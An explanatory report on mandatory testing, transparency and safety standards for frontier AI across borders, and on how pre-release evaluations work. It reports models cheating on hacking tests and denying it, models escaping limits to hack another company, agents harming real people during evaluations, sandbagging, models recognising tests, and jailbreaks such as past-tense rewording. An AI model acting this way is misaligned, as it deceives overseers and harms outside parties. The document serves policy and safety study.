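# Mandatory testing, transparency and safety standards for AI across borders

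## What are these rules, and why do they cross borders?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can draft an essay, fix a program, answer a chemistry question and, given tools such as a web browser, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments are working out what to ask of the companies that make these models, and most proposals include one or more of a test before release, a duty to disclose, and a safety standard. Much of this began as voluntary practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, risk management in the industry was still largely voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few legal regimes had begun to require parts of it.

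The worry behind the rules is that a few people will do harm with abilities that most people use harmlessly. A model that finds software flaws for an engineer to repair will also find them for a thief. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Some of the dangers have since appeared in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, points to models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

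### How a developer makes a model and puts it into use

The developer is the company that trains the model, as distinct from the many businesses that build products on it. Training starts with a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the network further on chosen examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Much of a model's polish comes from this stage,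 as does its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

The developer ends up with a file of weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. An inspector learns very little from reading the file, because nobody wrote the model's abilities into it as lines of code, and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly. Somebody has to try the model out to learn what it can do, which is why so much of the argument about regulation is about testing.

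Deployment means putting a model to use, whether for customers or inside the company that made it. The developer usually builds the model into a larger system first, adding features such as filters, a chat window and web search. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. People outside the company can reach a model in one of two ways. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and receive users' requests over the internet, either from an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, the most common kind of release, and open weights with no restrictions on use came second.

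Whether a developer publishes a model's weights matters a great deal to regulators. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, quickly tighten a filter or switch the model off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. A check can therefore hold back such a model only if it happens before publication.

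### Three tools and three duties

A pre-release test checks a model for abilities or weaknesses that would make it dangerous to release. The United States has a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. Under an order that President Trump signed in 2026, developers can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattack, with a 30-day window for review. The government gains no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed the testing framework that August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

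The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, stresses in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that frontier testing often means checking for dangerous abilities that developers hope not to find. This differs from verifying that a product is safe or reliable. A good result shows that the testers did not find the ability they were looking for, and how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly they searched.

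California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is an example of a disclosure law. The statute, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They may redact parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

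A safety standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements or test methods. One for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how auditors review the work. It does not limit what a model may be able to do, so a company could be certified under it and still release a dangerous model. A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when a law or contract refers to it. The California law already does this in a mild way by requiring large developers to document how their practices line up with national and international standards.

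These tools involve three separate duties, which public debate tends to confuse. Suppose the fear is that a model could help someone make a nerve agent. A law could require the developer to test for that and hold the model back if it fails, which is a duty to act. It could require the developer to publish which tests it ran and what it found, which is a duty to report. Or it could require the developer to let an outside body rerun the tests and read the records, which is a duty to be checked. If the law requires only reporting, a company can comply by publishing an honest account of a poor test. And if no outsider has a right to check, readers have little way to tell whether the account is honest.

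California's legislators seem to have recognized the first of these problems. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they state that they intend to create more transparency, but that collective safety will also depend on developers taking due care. On the second problem, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's design as "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The federal scheme for hacking tests, by contrast, offers a check by outsiders but doesn't require anyone to submit to it.

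### Why the rules cross borders

Few countries have a frontier developer of their own to regulate. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Britain, France and Canada. The count is rough because it relies on a hand-picked list and credits a model with authors in two countries to both. It also covers "notable" models, a wider class than "frontier" models. Counting only frontier models would probably show greater concentration.

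AI use is spread far more widely than AI development. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates from the company's own usage data that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of that year. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. The United States, home of most leading developers, came 21st with 31.3%.

For most governments, regulating frontier models means regulating foreign companies. A developer typically trains one model and offers it in many countries, so a change to the weights that one government requires may reach users everywhere, and so may a flaw that one government misses. The same facts make some governments reluctant to act. On 6 December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier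 AI testing* (2026), he argued that development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it passed a law alone. Whether developers would stay out of a market that size depends on bargaining power.

A country's rules can reach a developer abroad in three ways. One is through conditions for selling in its market, an approach the European Union has taken. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, the law applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It also covers foreign firms when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. (The act uses "provider" for roughly what this text calls a developer, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.) Such conditions affect only companies that want access to the market.

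Shared standards with mutual recognition are another route. Countries agree on what a test must show and how to run it, then accept each other's results or certificates, so a developer does not have to repeat the same test in each country. This requires a detailed standard, and participants in the ITU's discussions complained that formal standards take much too long to write.

The remaining route is agreement between states, which can be anything from a treaty to a working arrangement between two agencies. Britain and Canada renewed one of the looser arrangements in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits their AI institutes to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards. Much of what such arrangements achieve depends on the country where the developers are. The Trump administration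 had cut off British testers' early access to American models by asking companies not to give new ones to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, before release. It then restored that access by reversing the request, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

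People who want compulsory testing for AI often point to two industries that already have it. One is aviation, where the manufacturer of a new airliner applies to its national aviation authority for a type certificate. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which safety requirements apply to the design. The manufacturer then shows through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets each requirement, and the authority's engineers witness some of this work. The manufacturer also needs approval for its factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. If a fault appears in service, the authority can order repairs or ground all aircraft of that type. Foreign authorities generally build on the first certificate instead of repeating the whole process.

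Medicines follow a similar path. A company studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals, obtains permission to try it in people, and normally runs three phases of trials, each larger than the last. It sends the results to the regulator, whose reviewers judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular disease, dose and group of patients. The company may sell the drug only if the regulator approves it, and must keep reporting side effects once it is on sale. Countries mostly make this decision for themselves, though some accept one another's factory inspections.

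In both cases the company produces the evidence and someone else decides. American frontier developers also produce evidence, but under the federal scheme they still decide whether to launch. A law could change that, but other differences would remain under any law.

An AI model, unlike an airliner or a drug approved for named conditions, has countless uses, many of which its developer never thought of, so no testing programme can cover them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. It is also unclear whether to test models or the products built on them. In the ITU's report, Boulbaba Ben Amor of Inception, an AI company in the Emirati group G42, urged policymakers to evaluate finished products as well as the models inside them, since people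 deal with the products. But results from one product are little help in judging the next one built on the same weights.

Developers also keep adjusting a model after launch, with further training, new tools and new sources of data, whereas an aircraft design stays the same until the authority approves a modification. Requiring a new approval for every adjustment would stall updates, including those that fix safety faults, but if no adjustment required one, the original approval would soon no longer describe the product in use. California seeks a compromise with the phrase "substantially modified version", and its effect depends largely on how officials interpret it.

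Finally, AI models do not pass through customs. Inspectors can hold a shipment of medicine at a port or refuse an aircraft permission to fly, but requests to a model on a foreign server travel as ordinary internet traffic, and open weights can be downloaded from abroad. A government that wants to keep an unapproved model out has to put pressure on the developer, on local businesses that use the model, or on the network.

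### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments first took up these questions together at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union, describes many AI risks as inherently international and assigns frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. Four developers also agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,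 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies could still withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the public benefit. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, attention had moved towards spreading AI's benefits, and the declaration signed there by 86 countries and two international organisations contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Binding rules have come from legislatures, including those in Brussels and Sacramento, while the voluntary pledges continue. In December 2026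 LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles". Days earlier, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI for the country's G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the proposal as including incident reporting and independent safety checks.

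## What does a rigorous test before release involve?

Voluntary pledges to test a model mostly let the company decide how thorough the testing will be, so it can keep its promise with an afternoon of questions or with months of work. The more careful testers follow a similar sequence. They describe how a harm could come about, decide what level of ability would matter, and build tasks that require it. They then try hard to get the model to succeed, compare its score with something familiar, and test the safeguards separately. Finally, someone decides what the result permits and writes a report. Specialists call this kind of structured test an evaluation.

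### The feared harm and the pass mark

Testers start with a written account of how somebody could cause harm, which security specialists call a threat model. A criminal who wants to steal a company's files, for example, has to get into the network, obtain passwords, move between machines and copy the files out. Testers need to know which of these steps currently stops such criminals, because an AI model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. In biology, an amateur may fail because he lacks laboratory skill rather than knowledge, in which case a quiz on textbook biology would measure the wrong thing.

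The next step is to define the level of ability that would matter. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches Critical, the top level for hacking, if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets.

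A developer should set this mark before it sees the results. If it waits until it has a score and a launch date is near, it will be tempted to set the mark just above that score. Even a definition written early leaves room for argument over words such as "many" and "hardened", so testers do better to name the tasks and the score that would count as reaching the mark.

They should also decide in advance what happens if the evidence is unclear. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had performed so strongly in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. A rule that requires stricter safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability is far more demanding than one that requires them only after the ability is proven.

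### Building the tasks

For hacking, testers often begin with capture-the-flag challenges, borrowed from competitions among human security specialists. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or machine, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. Scoring is automatic because only one string is correct. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, made by Anthropic, succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time in an April 2026 test. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

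Each challenge isolates one skill, but a real break-in takes dozens of steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers also count the steps completed, which lets them learn from failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

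Testers have to interpret failures carefully. Mythos Preview could not complete another range, which AISI had built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack industrial systems.

Simulations are also easier than real attacks in some ways. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Testers can get closer to real conditions by testing a model on real software, as the security firm Irregular did. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several zero-days that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be open to attack, so readers can't yet check much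 of this finding for themselves.

Realistic tests can also cause harm themselves. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents (models working on their own with tools) had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking evaluation. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, started to monitor runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests.

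### Getting the model to do its best

A careless tester can easily make a strong model look weak. For instance, a model that could solve a hacking task with a command line will fail it if it cannot run code. Removing such obstacles is called elicitation, and it is the main factor in whether a low score shows that a model lacks the ability being tested.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes its testing routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between them. They try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then take the real measurement on a separate, larger set, because scores on the practice tasks would partly reflect these adjustments. METR runs each task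 six times, for around 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated, and staff check whether the model had a large enough budget.

Budgets matter because a model often does better if it can work for longer. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared the limit. An attacker with the money for more tokens could expect better results than AISI got.

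Thorough elicitation also means switching off the model's refusals, and sometimes training it further on the kind of task being tested. Testers need the developer's help to do this with a closed model, but anyone can do it with an open-weight model after release. A tester who skips this step on an open-weight model will therefore underestimate the capabilities users will soon have.

Testers often pay too little attention to how many times a model attempts each task. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. An attacker may need only one success, and at a true rate of 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one. Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The Decoder reported that when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on The Last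 Ones, it finished 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally able models could easily differ by that much over ten attempts, though the newer version may well be better.

### Comparison with people, and METR's time horizon

A score of 73% means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks, so testers often compare it with an older model's score. If a model that has been on sale for a year without trouble does equally well, the new one probably adds little danger. But small increases can add up even if each looks harmless compared with the previous model, so testers also need a fixed point of comparison. Human performance is the obvious candidate.

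At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, turned the human comparison into a single number, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person does not distort much. It then plots a model's success on each task against the human time and fits an S-shaped curve. One way of writing the curve is

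P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. So the horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model will succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and on 20% of 32-hour tasks.

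The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At the horizon length, a model's chance of success varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

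The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, using a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had given a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Replacing tasks takes more work as horizons grow. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

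*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into as little as about 12 or as much as about 62.

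METR's time horizons also depend on which tasks it tests. Most are software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the work that people pay for. Its November update included some tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons for the work that OpenAI and Google do internally with horizons inferred from benchmark scores, both at 80% success. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. Because the comparison relies on estimates derived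 from another index, it is stronger evidence against extrapolating from METR's chart than against METR's measurements.

The time horizon seems most useful to a regulator as a measure of how fast AI capabilities are improving. The trend has held up under reanalysis and gives some warning of how soon a set of tests will be out of date. The time horizon would be a poor pass mark, because its level is uncertain by a factor of two or more and because a long horizon on software tasks does not show whether a model can help with a particular crime.

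### Trials with novices

In biology, the worry is that a model could help beginners overcome obstacles that now stop them. The most direct way to check for this is a controlled trial like those used for medicines. Testers randomly assign people with little relevant training to two groups. One group may use only the internet, while the other may also use the model with its refusals switched off. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time.

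To avoid making anything dangerous, participants either write plans, which experts grade without knowing whether the writer had access to the model, or do laboratory work with harmless materials that requires similar skills. The difference in results between the groups with and without the model is its "uplift".

OpenAI published an early trial along these lines in January 2024, using GPT-4. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. GPT-4 is now so far behind current models that we can learn almost nothing about them from this result, but small samples are still a problem. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% with one. To have a four-in-five chance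 of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, testers would need about 200 people in each group. A trial with 25 in each would probably miss it, and the developer could then truthfully report that it had found no significant effect.

Other features of these trials can hide an effect. Paid volunteers give up sooner than a determined attacker would, and people who are new to AI get less out of it, so good testers train the participants first. Web searches now include AI-written answers, so the group without the model may be getting help from another one. Trials that assess only written plans don't test manual skill, where many amateurs would fail. Laboratory trials do, but they take weeks or months, and by then the developer may have a newer model.

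Because of the expense, developers tend to screen models with cheaper tests, such as question sets about laboratory problems or long sessions in which biologists probe the model. These tests can show that a model lacks knowledge, but not that a knowledgeable model would help a beginner succeed. This is probably one reason the developers that added safeguards in 2025 could say only that they had not ruled out such help.

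### Attacking the safeguards

All the tests so far measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. Other tests measure how well the safeguards work. The two kinds of test need separate reports, because a model with a dangerous ability and strong safeguards calls for a different decision from a harmless model with no safeguards.

A closed model usually has several layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds filters that scan inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. Testers attack these layers as a criminal would. They look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and above all for universal ones, which work on many requests. People do some of this work, and AI models do much of the rest by generating and refining attacks automatically. The OpenAI safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes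 testing by its own staff and by outsiders, new rounds of automated attacks, and repeat tests to check that old jailbreaks no longer work.

In OpenAI's tests with a set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one in twelve requests still got through. The percentage also depends on which jailbreaks are in the set, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. It would be more informative to measure how many hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak, and whether the company's monitoring detects the team first. Testers should also send ordinary requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

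Each version of a model that people can use needs its own test. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to a smaller group of approved security specialists. That version refuses fewer requests, so OpenAI has to rely partly on vetting and monitoring those users to prevent misuse. Safeguard tests are least informative for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

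### Does the model act as its developer intends?

Besides checking whether people can misuse a model, testers check whether it does things that neither its user nor its developer wants. They usually set up a situation in which misbehaving would help the model succeed. For example, they might give it a task it cannot complete honestly, leave open a shortcut that the instructions forbid, and record what it does. Afterwards they can ask the model what it did.

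AISI tested five frontier models for cheating in 2026. All five cheated on hacking tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). OpenAI based one of its tests on an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped their limits during internal testing and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). The test gave models impossible tasks with neighbouring servers within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol probed those servers 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a developer that has just had an accident will naturally train against a repeat, and good behaviour in that one situation may not carry over to others.

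A rigorous test also checks whether a model cheats, which may raise its score above its true ability, or holds back on purpose, which lowers its score. When METR tested GPT-5 before release in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs of either. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and that the review detected many cases of cheating. Testing is further complicated because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

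### A worked example: AISI and Zero Energy

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 has most of these elements. The harm it tested for was an unaided break-in to a well-defended company. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the simulated network of an imaginary firm doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find, as it had in earlier simulated networks, so a model had to discover a way in that the builders did not know about.

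OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of the model. AISI ran it from 10 to 13 November with its hacking safeguards switched off, and compared it with two older models. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main results. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. AISI must have had several runs going at once, since 12 consecutive runs of around 15 hours each would not fit into four days.

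Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, even for a small sample. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts less than one time in twenty. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret, and AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the range was not trivially easy, because a frontier model from July could not solve it under AISI's conditions.

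The test conditions helped the models in some ways and hindered them in others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. In effect, they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The network had automated security controls, but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. Unlike a real attacker, they had no internet access. AISI plans to test separately for breaking in from outside and for moving around once inside, which would remove the main ambiguity.

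AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of the model as Critical. They mainly address one half of the definition of that threshold, which is a novel attack on a hardened target from a broad goal. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, and AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The other half concerns zero-days in many real critical systems. A simulated network can offer little evidence about that, and Irregular's findings in real software are more relevant. A single test rarely covers a whole threshold, so whoever applies the threshold has to combine quite different kinds of results.

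### What the result permits, and what goes in the report

A safety framework should set out, before testing starts, what the developer will do in response to each result. The developer might release the model generally, release it with tighter safeguards, restrict it to approved customers, keep it inside the company under guard, or stop work on it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's test, with stricter limits on risky hacking help and additional vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Reaching the highest level of the framework therefore changed the conditions of the public release but did not prevent it, and the case for releasing the model now depends heavily on how well the safeguards work.

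A test can establish what a model is able to do, but people still have to judge how much risk to accept, so similar scores can lead to different decisions. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview so dangerous that it announced the model alongside a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts.

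The report should give a competent reader enough detail to judge how much the result is worth. A statement that a model "underwent extensive testing" gives the reader nothing to assess. The testers should state which version of the model they had, whether the safeguards were on, what tools and budget the model got, how many times it tried, and what they compared it with. They should also disclose whatever went wrong, as AISI did when it reported the mistake in its set-up and the run it lost to a technical fault, even though neither made the institute look good.

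### Who tests, for how long, and when

A developer knows its model best and can test it throughout training, but it also loses money if the result delays a launch. An outside tester doesn't have that conflict, provided that the developer cannot choose which results to publish. Outsiders still depend on the developer for information. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. People disagree about how far such answers can replace direct access. It probably makes sense for the developer to run the full range of tests and for outsiders to repeat those on which the release decision depends.

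The time available before release limits how much evaluators can test. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement alone, partly because equipment and tasks break and staff have to restart runs. AISI finished its test of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had already spent five months on the range and the model solved it quickly. If the model had failed, AISI would have had little time to try other scaffolds or larger budgets, so the failure would have been weak evidence of safety.

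A test just before public release may also come too late. Developers use new models internally before release, when a model may have access to valuable code and computers, and fewer people outside the company know that it exists. OpenAI's July incident happened during internal testing. To catch that kind of danger, a tester has to examine the model before staff use it widely, while it is still unfinished. Further training can then change the result, as may have happened between the two versions of Mythos Preview, so the tester has to repeat at least the most important tests on the version the company intends to release.

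## How far can a passed test be trusted?

Even a tester who does all of this well sees only a small part of what the model will do once millions of people use it. Anyone who treats a pass as evidence of safety is inferring the rest from that sample, and simple arithmetic limits how much they can infer.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without misbehaving once is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a value of p as ruled out if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, when p is small,

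p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after 300 clean trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. If the model fails even once, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs more than half as many trials again to reach the same assurance.

A service that answers ten million requests a day would fail 100 times a day if it failed on one request in 100,000. Software can put 300,000 short questions to a model and score the replies, but long tasks cost far more. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million. Testing can show fairly cheaply that a model doesn't misbehave often, but it can seldom show that misbehavior is rare enough when a single failure could be a disaster.

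The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 prompts and rewords each ten times, the model may respond the same way to all ten versions. In the worst case, the 300 trials then provide no more information than 30, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

### Test cases and real cases

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will encounter after release. They never quite are, because testers can't foresee every use and attackers choose their inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. This trick may be so rare among ordinary requests that a random sample misses it, yet still work repeatedly for anyone who has found it.

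The same assessment gives two further reasons for the gap between test results and real behaviour. First, many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Second, models can score well and still behave badly in use. When researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. The assessment concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give the quantified assurance that older safety-critical industries often have to provide.

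An obvious response is to build tests from real use. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write its own. This gives testers many realistic prompts, which should help a good deal in finding everyday failures. It helps less with new kinds of use, since the conversations come from people who were using older models. It is also hard to apply to agents, because a recording of a computer network does not include responses to actions the earlier model never took.

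### Can a model recognise a test?

A model may also be able to tell unrealistic tests from real use, which specialists call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

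*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. All 12 models did much better than chance, scoring from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

The exact scores depend on the method. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, because all the models judged Claude's conversations to be more like real use. These effects are large enough to change the ranking of the models, but too small to account for the general result.

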